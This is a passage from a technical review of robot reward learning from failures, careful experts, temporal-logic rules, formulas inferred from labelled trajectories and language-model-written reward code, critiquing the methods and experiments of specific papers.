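Lee and colleagues' results suggest that this matters. Adding synthetic failures to the 4-billion-parameter model's training data cut its overall error from 1.450 to 0.845. But on RoboArena, where the failures are real, the error was 0.797 without the synthetic failures and 0.806 with them. The large overall gain is unsurprising, because without synthetic failures, every training example from sources other than RoboArena had a perfect score, while the benchmark included synthetic failures from those sources.

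Synthetic failures may still help a model recognise real ones. Both models had trained on RoboArena's real failures, which may have left little for the synthetic ones to add. A better test would remove the real failures from training and check whether the synthetic ones could replace them.

Simulated collisions and drops look more like real failures, but the same doubt applies. DenseReward's error was 0.081 in the simulator that produced its staged failures and 0.259 on DROID, a dataset of real-robot recordings, even though its training data included 2,986 DROID episodes. Some of that gap may come from the cameras, the tasks or less consistent labels. The staged failures are also unusually clear, because each has one known cause and the automatic checks remove ambiguous runs. A real gripper may hold an object loosely for several seconds before dropping it, and *Robometer* acknowledges that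 a model working from video cannot measure grip stability or contact forces.

### What careful experts already reveal

A robot may not need failed demonstrations, because a good demonstrator already avoids what the robot should avoid. Shiarlis and colleagues' results partly support this. In the contrasting simulation and with the telepresence data, ordinary IRL avoided the failing demonstrator's behaviour about as well as the new method did. Failures made a clear difference to this avoidance in the complementary simulation, where the successful demonstrator did not care about the obstacle.

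An expert's avoidance of an outcome does not by itself show how bad that outcome would be. She may walk the same path beside a cliff whether the penalty for falling is 100 points or 10,000. Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, argue that she would take more care when the penalty was larger, so an observer could infer its size, without anyone falling, from what she gives up to be careful.

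They tested this on a four-by-six grid with a cliff along one side. The expert chooses a direction and a level of care c. She moves as intended with probability 1 − 2^(−c) and otherwise in a random direction, so raising c by one halves the chance of a random move. Each added level of care carries the same penalty.

A simplified calculation for one step beside the cliff shows how the inference works. Suppose that each level deducts 1 point, a fall deducts L points, and a quarter of slips lead over the edge while the rest are harmless. The last level the expert chose reduced her expected loss by L/4 × 2^(−c), which must be at least 1 point. The next level would have reduced it by half as much, which must be at most 1 point. L is therefore between 4 × 2^c and 8 × 2^c. Choosing c = 5 implies a loss of 128 to 256 points from a fall, and choosing c = 8 implies 1,024 to 2,048.

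Hanslope and Aitchison recovered a severe penalty for the cliff from 100 demonstrations by a computer-controlled expert. A standard method that didn't account for carefulness found the cliff but greatly underestimated the penalty, even with 10,000 demonstrations. They repeated the test with a person, who held down an arrow key for longer to move more carefully. Ten games were enough to recover a severe penalty, although the inferred rewards varied considerably.

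The person was one of the two researchers and understood the grid and the best policy. The standard method also learned in a version of the grid where moves never went astray, so the methods differed in more than the carefulness signal. In the computer test, the learner favored rewards that made the expert's choices look better by the widest margin, up to a maximum of 1,000. That limit may have affected the size of the inferred penalty.

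The experiment still helps explain a result from Shiarlis and colleagues. In their contrasting simulation, ordinary IRL learned a reward that was flat around the obstacle, while the version that used failures learned a low reward there. Their robot always moved exactly as commanded, so its demonstrator could safely pass close to the obstacle and had no reason to take extra care. Neither study compared careful experts with failed demonstrations on the same task.

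Carefulness is also harder to measure at a kitchen table than in a game. Hanslope and Aitchison suggest using the speed of a person's movements, but someone may slow down because she is tired or lining up a difficult grasp. She also won't take care around a glass she has not noticed. If she slows down beside a glass and a bowl, her speed does not show which of them worries her. A pair of labelled paths, one touching only the glass and the other only the bowl, could show which it is.

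## Demonstrations scored against a written rule

A person who knows that she is worried about the glass, not the bowl, can also write that down as a rule. *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021), from the University of Southern California, combines such rules with demonstrations. The rules determine how good each demonstration is, and the demonstrations give the robot paths to learn from. The robot therefore receives the specification instead of having to guess it.

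### Always, eventually and until

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time. Its simplest formulas are inequalities that are true or false at each step, such as "the shaker is at least 10 cm from the glass". Three operators turn such inequalities into rules about a whole trajectory.

"Always", written G, requires the inequality to hold at every step, and "eventually", written F, requires it to hold at at least one step. "Until", written U, requires one condition to hold at every step before a second comes true, and the second must come true at some point. An example is "keep the shaker upright until the hand is over the goal". Each operator can carry a time window, so F[0,30] means "at some step between 0 and 30".

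The robustness of a trajectory is the margin by which it satisfies the formula (positive) or violates it (negative). For "always at least 10 cm from the glass", the robustness is the smallest distance from the glass at any step, minus 10 cm.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First path, distance in cm | 25 | 14 | 8 | 12 | 30 | |
| First path, margin | 15 | 4 | −2 | 2 | 20 | −2 |
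| Second path, distance in cm | 25 | 16 | 13 | 15 | 30 | |
| Second path, margin | 15 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 20 | +3 |

"Eventually" takes the largest margin instead of the smallest. For "until", a program goes through each step at which the second condition might come true. At each one, it finds the smallest value among the second condition's margin at that step and the first condition's margins at all earlier steps. The robustness is the largest of these values. If the shaker stays at least 4 degrees within its tilt limit and the hand arrives 3 cm inside the goal area, the robustness is 3, even though this compares degrees with centimetres. Puranic and colleagues suggest mapping robustness values to a common range before combining them.

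The robustness score leaves out some things a person may care about. A path that comes within 13 cm of the glass once and a path that stays 13 cm away throughout both score +3. The score also adds a preference that the rule does not contain. A path that stays 40 cm away scores +30, but someone who asked for 10 cm may see no benefit in it over the path that stays 13 cm away.

### From rule scores to a reward

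Puranic and colleagues divide the rules into hard ones, which the robot must always obey, and soft ones, such as efficiency, which it may trade against each other. The user arranges all the rules in a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of arrows that never lead back to where they started. An arrow from one rule to another means that the first takes priority. A rule's weight is the total number of rules minus the number that come before it in the graph. A softmax, which exponentiates the weights and divides by their sum, then turns them into shares. For the rules in their first experiment, the calculation gives:

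| Rule | Formula | Kind | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstacles | G(distance to obstacle ≥ 1) | Hard | 3 | 67% |
| Reach the goal | F(distance to goal < 1) | Soft | 2 | 24% |
| Reach it as fast as possible | F(t ≤ T_goal) | Soft | 1 | 9% |

A demonstration's score is the sum of its robustness values, each multiplied by its rule's share. If the three values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, the score is about 0.26.

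In a good demonstration of L steps, step l receives a reward of l/L times the score. With a score of 0.6 and five steps, the rewards are 0.12, 0.24, 0.36, 0.48 and 0.60, so they rise towards the goal. In a bad demonstration, only the states that break a hard rule receive the score, which should be negative, and the others receive zero. On the first path past the glass, the method would penalise only step 3.

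This helps find where a failed attempt went wrong, but it identifies the step that broke the rule, not the earlier mistake that may have caused it. It also works only for "always" rules, because when a robot never reaches the goal, no single step is responsible.

The written definition of a good demonstration requires it to satisfy every rule, but the published algorithm checks only the hard rules. A path that avoids the obstacles but stops halfway therefore passes the algorithm's check, even though it doesn't meet the definition. If the path's score is positive, the algorithm places rising rewards along a route that never reaches the goal. Some of the experiments included an incomplete demonstration, so the difference could matter.

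Finally, the program ranks the demonstrations by score and multiplies each one's rewards by its rank, so that better demonstrations count for more. It then adds up the weighted rewards for each state and normalises the totals. States that appear in no demonstration keep a reward of zero.

The robot then learns a policy by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. Puranic and colleagues modified it to end an attempt as soon as it violates a hard rule, and to add the robustness of the path so far, under the hard rules, to the reward at every step. They liken this addition to potential-based shaping and infer that it leaves the best policy unchanged. That guarantee requires the bonuses to cancel along the path, and these do not. A robot that stays two cells from every obstacle has a margin of 1, so it collects an extra point at each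 step and could in principle gain by wandering.

### Three demonstrations against sixty

In the main experiments, users gave demonstrations by clicking through grids of 5 by 5, 7 by 7 and 10 by 10 cells with randomly placed obstacles. The smallest grid had one good and one bad demonstration, and the larger ones had two good, one bad and one incomplete. The learned policies satisfied all the rules from the given starting positions, and the robot visited both goals on grids that had two.

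Puranic and colleagues also tested the method on FrozenLake, a grid with holes to avoid, and Mountain Car, in which a car has to reach a flag. Both tasks come from OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard test environments. Q-learning programs produced the demonstrations for both tasks, so these tests do not show how the method handles human mistakes. The method needed fewer exploration steps than Q-learning with hand-written rewards, and in Mountain Car its worst average was better than the other method's best.

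The most striking comparison is with maximum causal entropy IRL, the same kind of IRL that the work on learning from failure used as its starting point. On a 5 by 5 grid, Puranic and colleagues write that IRL needed at least 60 optimal demonstrations to recover an approximate reward, while their method recovered a more accurate one from three, two good and one bad. Their summary of all the environments gives these numbers of demonstrations:

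| Environment | IRL | Rules and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5 grid | 70 | 3 |
| 7 by 7 grid | 150 | 5 |
| FrozenLake, 4 by 4 | 150 | 4 |
| FrozenLake, 8 by 8 | 800 | 5 |
| Mountain Car | 10–20 | 2–3 |

For the smallest grid, the summary lists 70 demonstrations, but the published picture of the IRL reward comes from only 50.

The comparison isn't a fair test of how well the two methods learn from demonstrations. IRL must infer which cells to avoid from the paths alone. The other method receives rules that name the obstacles and the goal, along with functions that measure the distance to each. On the 5 by 5 grid, the true reward is 2 at the goal, 0 in the two cells to avoid and 1 everywhere else, and the first two rules are nearly a description of that reward. Testing a third program with the rules but no demonstrations would show how much the three demonstrations added.

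The measure also puts IRL at a disadvantage. Puranic and colleagues compare maps of the learned rewards with a map of the true one, but an IRL reward might differ from the true reward and still produce the best path, so regret would be a better measure.

The comparison is more reasonable as a practical one. Someone who wants a robot to cross a room can either collect dozens of perfect paths or write three formulas and collect a few imperfect paths. The second option probably takes less time for a person who knows the logic, and the formulas also apply to other rooms.

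### Longer tasks and continuous movement

Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis extended the method beyond grids in *Learning From Demonstrations Using Signal Temporal Logic in Stochastic and Continuous Domains*. A continuous space has too many states to list, so a neural network learns from the rewards of the demonstrated states and estimates the rewards of the others.

The extended method still fixes the reward before the robot starts to practise. Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2023), in *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning*, instead alternate between updating the reward and updating the policy, using simulated robot arms. The robot tries to maximise the sum of its robustness values minus λ times the sum of the differences between every pair of them. Suppose one path has robustness values of 3, 0 and 1 on three rules and another has 2, 1 and 1. Both sets of values add up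 to 4, but the differences add up to 6 for the first path and 2 for the second. With λ = 0.5, the totals are 1 and 3, so the robot prefers the second path, whose values are more even.

A large λ can make this preference excessive. At λ = 0.9, the path that scores 3, 0 and 1 has a total of −1.4, so the robot would choose a path that scores 0 on all three rules, even though that path is worse on two rules and better on none.

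The loop is meant to let the robot do better than its demonstrators, where "better" means scoring higher on the rules. Puranic and colleagues assume that the rules express the task unambiguously. The robot's behaviour depends more on this assumption as it moves further from the demonstrations.

*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) explains that robustness is also an awkward reward for step-by-step learning because it depends on the whole history. Once the shaker has come within 8 cm of the glass, the path's robustness cannot rise above −2. Passing another glass at 9 cm then doesn't lower the robustness any further, although the same move would have been a violation on a path with no earlier violations. The paper's solution gives the robot a compact memory of which parts of the formula it still has to satisfy.

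Bozkurt and colleagues maximise the probability of satisfying the formula rather than average robustness. Maximising the average would favour a policy that scores +20 half the time and −5 the other half over one that always scores +1, even though the first breaks the rule half the time and the second never does. They state that any policy with the maximum total reward satisfies the formula with probability 1. This guarantee applies to the formula as written, including any mistakes in it.

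### Learning which rule matters most

Arranging many rules by priority is a burden. *Learning Performance Graphs From Demonstrations via Task-Based Evaluations* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2022) uses an algorithm called PeGLearn to infer the graph from the demonstrations. For each demonstration, the algorithm draws an arrow from a rule the demonstrator satisfied well to one she satisfied less well, unless the two scores are nearly equal. It then averages the arrows over all the demonstrations, cancels opposing ones and computes the weights as before.

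PeGLearn treats a high score as a sign of importance. Suppose a kitchen demonstrator scores 0.9 on "stay above the table", 0.5 on "reach the goal" and 0.2 on "keep away from the glass". PeGLearn gives the three rules 67%, 24% and 9% of the weight. But staying above the table is easy, and her margin at the glass may be small only because the table is crowded. The rule she was most worried about would then count least. This would violate Puranic and colleagues' assumption that demonstrators' performance accurately reflects their intentions.

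They tested the learned priorities on a simulated MiR100, a wheeled industrial robot, using 30 demonstrations, half of them failures. Over 100 trials, the robot reached its goal 79% of the time with one learning algorithm and 90% with another, compared with 81% and 93% for an expert-designed reward. These are good results from poor demonstrations, but the demonstrations came from an agent trained on that same expert reward. The results also don't show that the learned priorities mattered, since equal weights might have done as well.

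A study with 146 people tested the priorities more directly. Each participant watched five videos of one of the researchers driving a simulated car. They rated how well the driver kept to the lane centre, the speed limit and a safe distance, and ranked the three rules. PeGLearn's ordering differed from the participants' in 47.5% of positions on average, compared with 66.0% for a random ordering and 72.4% for a clustering method.

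PeGLearn did clearly better than chance, though it disagreed with people on nearly half the positions. Beating the clustering method means little, since that method did worse than random guessing. The participants were judging what they saw the driver do, so their agreement with PeGLearn is evidence that it measures performance roughly as people do, but not that it found what the driver cared about.

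### Repairing a demonstration before learning from it

In *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Temporal Behavior Tree-Guided Trajectory Repair*, Puranic, Baras and colleagues (2026) correct the path of a bad demonstration, whereas scoring the demonstration makes use of its mistakes but discards most of the path. They write the task as a temporal behaviour tree, which combines STL formulas into sequences, alternatives and requirements such as "at least two of these three".

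An optimiser then looks for a path that satisfies the tree and that a simple model of the robot could follow, while keeping the sum of its distances from the original at each step as small as possible. On the first path past the glass, it could move the third point 2 cm outwards and leave the other four alone, if the robot can make that turn. The repaired path has a robustness of exactly zero, so it obeys the rule with no margin.

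The repaired paths provide a shaping bonus rather than a route for the robot to copy. The bonus is higher near a repaired position and lower beyond a set distance from all repaired positions. Unlike the 2021 addition to Q-learning, this bonus is potential-based, so it leaves the best policy unchanged.

In a simulated task with randomly placed obstacles, a single robot trained using repaired demonstrations and one trained on an expert-designed reward both reached the goal in all 100 test episodes, with similar collision costs. With two robots, both methods again always succeeded, but the repair-based method had a 47% lower cost rate. This is encouraging, especially because the 50 demonstrations came from an agent that had never been penalised for collisions. But the comparison does not isolate the benefit of repair, because the baseline used a different reward and no demonstrations. A baseline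 trained on the same demonstrations without repair would have been more useful.

Repair also always changes the demonstration to fit the rule, even when the rule is wrong. Suppose the rule requires 10 cm from every glass, and a demonstrator deliberately passes 8 cm from a plastic cup that the camera classifies as a glass. The optimiser moves her path away from the cup, which removes the only evidence that the rule was too broad.

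### A speed rule that slow paths satisfy

A robot that scores +3 on a rule has done what the person wanted only if she wrote the rule correctly. The third rule in the 2021 experiments, F(t ≤ T_goal), was probably written incorrectly. It is supposed to mean "reach the goal as fast as possible", where t is the current time and T_goal is the length of the shortest route. Read literally, it requires only that t be no greater than T_goal at some step, which is true at the first step of every path, including paths that take far longer than the shortest route or never reach the goal.

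The largest margin also occurs at the first step, so every path on a given map gets the same robustness, T_goal, and the rule cannot rank a quick demonstration above a slow one. If the values aren't rescaled, the rule can also lead the method to reward a collision. On the 5 by 5 grid, the shortest route takes at least eight moves, which adds at least 0.72 to every score, so a path that hits an obstacle and still reaches the goal scores about +0.30. Applying the tanh function to the values, one of the options Puranic and colleagues suggest, lowers that score to about −0.23.

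F[0,T_goal](distance to goal < 1) would express the intention much better, because it requires the robot to reach the goal before time runs out. The experiments could not easily reveal the mistake because Q-learning discounts later rewards. Discounting already favours short routes, so the robot may hurry regardless of the rule.

The MiR100 experiment has a similar formula, F(T_min ≤ t ≤ T_max), meant to require reaching the goal in a reasonable time. Any run that lasts until T_min satisfies it, even if the robot never arrives, while a run that ends at the goal before T_min violates it. The researchers may have programmed a different formula from the one they printed, but they specialize in this logic, and a household user would presumably make more such mistakes.

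Demonstrations can correct some faults in a rule. If the rule omits plates but a careful user always steers around them, her paths place rewards on the cells she used, and the robot will tend to follow her there. The correction applies only to those cells, not to plates in general, so it may be lost when somebody rearranges the table. If the rule asks for 10 cm of clearance and she wants 20, her wide paths will also rank above narrow ones.

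A rule that is too strict is harder to correct. If the rule requires 20 cm and the demonstrator is happy with 12, the method classifies her demonstrations as bad and penalises the places she chose. More demonstrations of the same kind add more penalties, and the method doesn't lower its confidence in a rule when people keep breaking it.

Rules can also supply what demonstrations lack. In *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Innes and Ramamoorthy point out that demonstrations are often insufficient when they don't show a safety requirement, and let an expert add the requirement as a formula. In the scenes where every glass stood on the left, no number of demonstrated paths could distinguish "avoid glasses" from "keep right", but one formula about the distance to the glass can, provided that the robot can recognise a glass.

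A person can infer the formula from accepted and rejected paths, and can also check a written formula with little effort. She lists the demonstrations she considers good and looks for rules that they break. For each rule, she also draws a path that should fail it. One slow path would have passed the speed rule and exposed the mistake before training began.

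## Recovering a readable rule from accepted and rejected trajectories

People who can't write a temporal-logic formula can usually still accept some trajectories and reject others. Given trajectories labelled +1 (accepted) or −1 (rejected), a program can search for a formula that every accepted trajectory satisfies and every rejected one violates. Unlike the kitchen classifier, the formula is something a person can read before the robot acts on it.

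Most of the methods below use linear temporal logic (LTL), which has the same operators as STL plus "next", which refers to the following step. Its propositions, such as "near the glass", are either true or false at each step.

### Short formulas, wrong labels and missing rejections

Many formulas fit any finite set of labels. A program could describe each accepted trajectory in full and join the descriptions with "or", but the resulting formula would reject every new path. Programs therefore usually look for the shortest formula that fits, measured by the number of operators and propositions. Short formulas are also easier to interpret, as Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) note in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*. But the shortest formula can still be wrong. If "keep right" and "avoid glasses" both fit the labels and are equally short, the program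 could choose "keep right" when the intended rule is "avoid glasses".

One way to search is to build larger formulas from smaller ones and test each against the labels. Another is to encode the unknown formula as logical constraints and use a satisfiability (SAT) solver to find its operators.

If some labels may be wrong, the program can accept a formula that misclassifies up to a set share of the trajectories. With 20 trajectories and a limit of 25%, the formula can misclassify up to five. This allows for labeling mistakes, but it also allows formulas that get rare cases wrong. If only three of the 20 trajectories show a glass on the right, the program can still accept a formula that misclassifies all three.

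With only accepted trajectories, a formula that is always true fits perfectly. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) avoids this by using the robot's own attempts as rejected examples. It scores a formula by the share of the robot's trajectories that violate it, with a penalty for length and a score of zero if any expert trajectory violates it. The robot then learns to maximise task reward without violating the best formula, and its new trajectories join the rejected ones. However, if the robot finds a good route that the experts never tried, ILCL will look for a formula that forbids it.

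### Asking about a path on which two rules disagree

If every demonstration with the pepper shaker ends when the robot sets it down, the rules "always avoid the glass", "avoid the glass until the shaker is down" and "avoid the glass while holding the shaker" fit the demonstrations equally well.

| Path | Always avoid | Avoid until down | Avoid while holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays clear of the glass, sets the shaker down, stops | Accept | Accept | Accept |
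| Passes the glass, sets the shaker down, stops | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Sets the shaker down, then passes the glass with an empty hand | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Sets the shaker down, picks it up again, carries it past the glass | Reject | Accept | Reject |

Showing the person the third path would help separate the rules. If she rejects it, only "always avoid" remains. If she accepts it, perhaps because she is only worried about the shaker hitting the glass, showing her the fourth path separates the other two rules.

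Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, turned this idea into an algorithm. Their program first collects labels for ten trajectories. It lists all the formulas up to a certain size that fit those labels and takes a shortest one as its hypothesis. It then repeats four steps:

1. Pick another formula from the list as a rival.
2. Search for a trajectory that one of the two formulas accepts and the other rejects.
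3. If there is no such trajectory, the formulas are equivalent, so drop the rival without asking anything.
4. Otherwise, ask the person to label the trajectory, and delete every formula that disagrees with her label. If this deletes the hypothesis, the rival takes its place.

Each label eliminates either the hypothesis or the rival, and often many other formulas too. The program stops when it can no longer distinguish any remaining formula from the hypothesis.

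To find a trajectory for step 2, the program first tries all the very short ones. If none works, it extends a trajectory one step at a time and works out what must hold in the remaining steps for each formula to be true. For example, after a step in which neither a nor b holds, "a until b" has failed, but "eventually b" can still come true. If b holds at the next step, the trajectory satisfies "eventually b" but not "a until b".

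The search returns a shortest distinguishing trajectory, but asking a person to judge that trajectory is not always sensible. For "always avoid" and "avoid until down", it is the empty trajectory, in which the robot does nothing. This satisfies "always avoid" because the robot never comes near the glass, but it fails "avoid until down" because the robot never sets the shaker down. A person might reject it because the job isn't done, and the program would then delete "always avoid", even though the rejection had nothing to do with the glass. Asking only about complete trials would be better.

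### What the guarantee covers

Roy and Huang prove that if the program compares the hypothesis with every rival, it ends with a formula equivalent to the person's rule. The proof assumes that the rule is among the formulas searched, that every label is correct and that step 2 never misses a disagreement. In the worst case, each label eliminates only one distinct rule, so the guaranteed limit on the number of questions is very large.

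In practice, the program needed far fewer labels. Roy and Huang tested it with a simulated teacher on 36 target formulas, 20 with arbitrary trajectories over three propositions and 16 in small simulated worlds, such as an office and a taxi grid. The program found an equivalent formula in all 180 runs, using an average of 16.2 labels for arbitrary trajectories and 12.5 in the simulated worlds. These averages include the initial ten or fewer labels. The table shows how the number of labels grew with the size of the target formula for arbitrary trajectories.

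| Target size | Average labels | Average formulas generated | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.6 | 200 | 0.01 s |
| 5 | 15.7 | 55,800 | 0.1 s |
| 6 | 18.6 | 536,000 | 1.1 s |
| 7 | 20.9 | 3.9 million | 7.9 s |

The number of labels grows slowly because a good question can eliminate about half of the remaining formulas, and 22 halvings would reduce 3.9 million to one. Computation is the tighter limit. In a search of formulas with up to nine symbols, one run generated 31.4 million formulas and used 3.4 GB of memory. Roy and Huang also set the size limit just above the target's size, but that size wouldn't be known in practice.

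In each simulated world, two rules count as equivalent if they give the same result for every trajectory possible in that world. In the taxi world, "eventually deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver" count as the same rule because delivery is impossible without a pickup. The recovered rule may therefore fail to transfer to a world where delivery is possible without a pickup.

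Roy and Huang also tried a shortcut that stops once the three highest-ranked rivals yield no new question. In the simulated worlds, the program then ended with a wrong formula in 135 of 320 runs. When they tested these formulas on random trajectories, 60 tests exposed only 3 of the 135, and 300 tests exposed only 21. The others were wrong on at most 0.2% of random trajectories, so they would also have had excellent held-out accuracy. If a formula passes all 60 tests, one can be 95% confident only that its error rate on such trajectories is at most about 5%.

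### When the teacher is a person

The simulated teacher never made a mistake. One wrong label would permanently eliminate the correct formula, and a person who mislabels 5% of paths has a 44% chance of labeling 16 in a row correctly. Roy and Huang leave human teachers and noisy labels to future work.

According to *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2023), people make fewer mistakes when comparing two trajectories than when judging whether a single one is acceptable. The paper's method therefore uses both kinds of question. If a person prefers the wide path to the close one, the program can delete every rule that accepts the close path and rejects the wide one. The comparison does not show whether either path is good enough, so it usually eliminates fewer rules than a label on a single path. The method can also identify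 and ignore contradictory answers, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

A person can also explain what is wrong with a path. Roy and Huang's program asks questions such as "Is something required missing?" and can use the answers to restrict its search. Correct answers cut the average number of labels from 16.2 to 14.6 for arbitrary trajectories and from 12.5 to 10.5 in the simulated worlds. Wrong answers reduced success to 74 of 100 runs and 43 of 80. When the program used the answers only to decide which rivals to try first, wrong answers did no lasting harm, but correct answers saved almost no labels.

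### Errors in the recording

A correctly labeled trajectory can still contain recording errors, for example because the camera missed the glass for a moment. Fahim and colleagues assume that up to k true-or-false entries in each recording may be wrong. For each recording, they list every trajectory that differs from it in at most k entries, and they require the formula to fit at least one of them. A recording with 50 steps and three propositions has 150 entries, so k = 1 gives 151 trajectories, including the original.

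This flexibility weakens the evidence. If an accepted path comes near the glass for a single step, the program can treat that step as a sensor error, so the path no longer counts against the rule "always avoid the glass".

In Fahim and colleagues' main test, the true rule for an air conditioner was "whenever the room is hot and occupied, the air conditioner is on at the next step". In three of four cases, their method instead learned "whenever the air conditioner is on, the room is occupied". An air conditioner that never turns on satisfies the learned rule but leaves people in a hot room. In another test, the true rule was that a proposition must never hold, and the method learned only that it must not hold at the first step. For a robot at the kitchen table, that would turn "never go near the glass" into "don't start near the glass". Fahim and colleagues call their results preliminary.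 They judge the learned formulas closer to the true rules than those of earlier methods, but they do not measure how close.

### A confidence level for the label

Conformal prediction attaches a statistical guarantee to a classifier's output. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply it to learned STL formulas in *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference*. They score how badly the formula fits each labelled trajectory in a set held out from learning. The score is 0 if the robustness has the right sign and a comfortable margin, 1 if the robustness is close to zero, and a large number if the robustness is clearly on the wrong side.

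For a new trajectory, the program tries both labels and discards any that would make the trajectory an unusually bad fit. The output may therefore be "valid", "invalid", both or neither. If the new trajectory comes from the same distribution as the old ones, the output contains the true label with at least the chosen probability, such as 99%. Li and colleagues also use a smooth version of this calculation in training, so that the program learns formulas that usually lead to a single label.

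In one test, a simulated robot had to put block A and then block B in a basket without violating a constraint. The learned formula misclassified about 2.2% of test trajectories, compared with 5.4% for the same network without conformal training. At a confidence level of 99%, the output contained one label on average. But the formula requires only that block A stay inside a certain box from step 24 to step 38, and has no condition on block B.

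Li and colleagues describe this formula as simplified yet sufficient, and it is sufficient for predicting labels in their data. But a robot that used it as a reward could leave block B on the table and still receive the maximum reward. The guarantee concerns the labels of similar trajectories, so it doesn't rule out this failure. Reading the formula works better here than measuring its accuracy, because anyone who knows the task can see that the formula leaves out half of it.

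### Writing the reward as program code

Code can express more than a short formula can, including distances, partial credit and instructions in ordinary language. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write a Python reward function from expert trajectories. It uses evolutionary search, which repeatedly modifies a population of candidate functions and keeps the best.

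The language model first writes several reward functions from examples of expert and random behaviour. Each gets a fitness score, which is higher when the function gives high rewards to the experts' states and low rewards to the others. The search picks functions to revise, favouring those with high fitness. For each, the language model receives the code, some states that the function scored wrongly and the rewards it gave them, and writes a corrected version. The search keeps a population of 20 functions and runs for up to 100 rounds. An agent can also train on the best function, and its trajectories serve as further negative examples. *ILCL* uses the learner's own behaviour in the same way, and both methods risk penalising a good solution that the experts didn't show.

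BabyAI is a set of grid worlds in which an agent follows instructions such as "go to the red ball". The table compares agents trained on the true reward, on rewards from GRACE and on rewards from GAIL. GAIL is an established method that trains a neural network to tell expert behaviour from the agent's.

| Task | True reward | GAIL, 2,000 expert trajectories | GRACE, 8 expert trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
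| Go to the red ball | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Open two doors | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| Go to a door | 74% | 37% | 99% |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 79% | 20% | 35% |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 9% | 1% | 9% |
| Sort two balls by room (new) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Training with GRACE's reward sometimes works better than training with the true reward because GRACE's code gives partial credit for getting closer to the goal, while the true reward is given only for success. The comparison with GAIL is less fair than it looks because GRACE's functions receive a grid of numbers identifying each object and its colour, while GAIL's network works from pictures.

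Sapora and colleagues designed the three new tasks so that the language model could not have seen them in its training data. GRACE did much worse on these than on most of the standard tasks. Agents given the true reward also failed on two of them, so only the matching-door task is informative. On that task, GRACE achieved less than half the success rate of the true reward.

In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, GRACE roughly matched or beat GAIL on three of four simulated bodies, even when GAIL had 200 expert trajectories. On the humanoid, the most complex body, GAIL scored 6,521 and GRACE at most 5,921. Sapora and colleagues suggest that the language model handles long lists of numbers poorly.

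The GRACE paper also reports a test on AndroidWorld, where an agent operates a simulated phone. The test used three tasks in the Clock app, with 8 to 12 expert demonstrations per task. The paper shows successful training as a curve averaged over the three tasks, without a success rate for each. The negative examples came from other apps, such as Calendar, so recognising the Clock app would already separate many of them from the demonstrations.

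### Can people check a rule by reading it?

Sapora and colleagues describe their rewards as "inherently interpretable and verifiable", but their published reward code for a one-legged hopping robot includes a comment that describes the opposite of what the code does. The line commented "Bonus for negative feature 0" adds twice the feature's value when that value is negative, which lowers the reward. Together with two later lines, it deducts 2.5 points when feature 0 is −1 and 2 points when it is +1. The code also doesn't explain what feature 0 is. Rewards from GRACE trained the hopper almost as well as the true reward, so good performance would not have exposed the error.

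The reward for setting a timer has a subtler fault. The code first searches the screen for a number of minutes followed by a number of seconds, and if it finds them, it sets the hours to zero. If the screen displayed "1 hour 5 minutes 0 seconds", an agent asked for a five-minute timer would get the full reward. A programmer can find this fault by reading the code carefully, but she also needs to know how the app displays times.

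Omissions are harder to spot than mistakes because there is no wrong line to find. GRACE often wrote a reward that left out the order in which the agent opened the doors in the two-door task, and sometimes one that left out where the agent dropped the balls in the sorting task. Sapora and colleagues explain that a suitable negative example fixes such errors. But somebody has to think of that example, whereas Roy and Huang's program comes up with such examples automatically for formulas.

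A formula is shorter than a program but not necessarily easier to understand. On a finite trajectory, "always eventually near the charger" means only that the robot is near the charger at the last step, although it sounds as though the robot has to keep returning there. "Eventually always near the charger" means the same, unless the trajectory is empty. Roy and Huang list "always eventually" as the pattern for requirements about repetition, although it doesn't require any repetition over finite trajectories.

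They also cite Greenman and colleagues' 2023 study of misconceptions about LTL as evidence that formalising a requirement is error-prone, particularly for non-experts. None of the experiments described here had people read a learned rule and judge whether it was the one they wanted. Roy and Huang do not expect a non-expert to be able to tell whether a formula is right, so they designed their program never to require that judgement.

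A reader who understands the rule "always not near the glass" still has to trust the definition of "near". It could mean within 5 cm or 20 cm, measured from the shaker, the hand or the elbow. In an early BabyAI reward from GRACE, "yellow" stood for the number 3, which was also the number for purple, though the search later corrected this. A reader would have noticed that the two colours shared a number, but could not have told from the code which colour 3 really represented.

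The word "glass" is even harder, because a robot has to recognise glasses in a camera image. Sapora and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with "navigate to the cat", and suggest letting the code call a trained object detector. The line that calls the detector would be easy to read, but the detector is a neural network that nobody can check by reading. The person would have to test it on similar objects, as she would test the kitchen classifier.

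## Reward models that learn the wrong cue

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied reward models that learn the wrong cue, using simulations where the true reward was available in code. They trained the models on pairwise comparisons of trajectories, then trained policies to maximise the learned rewards.

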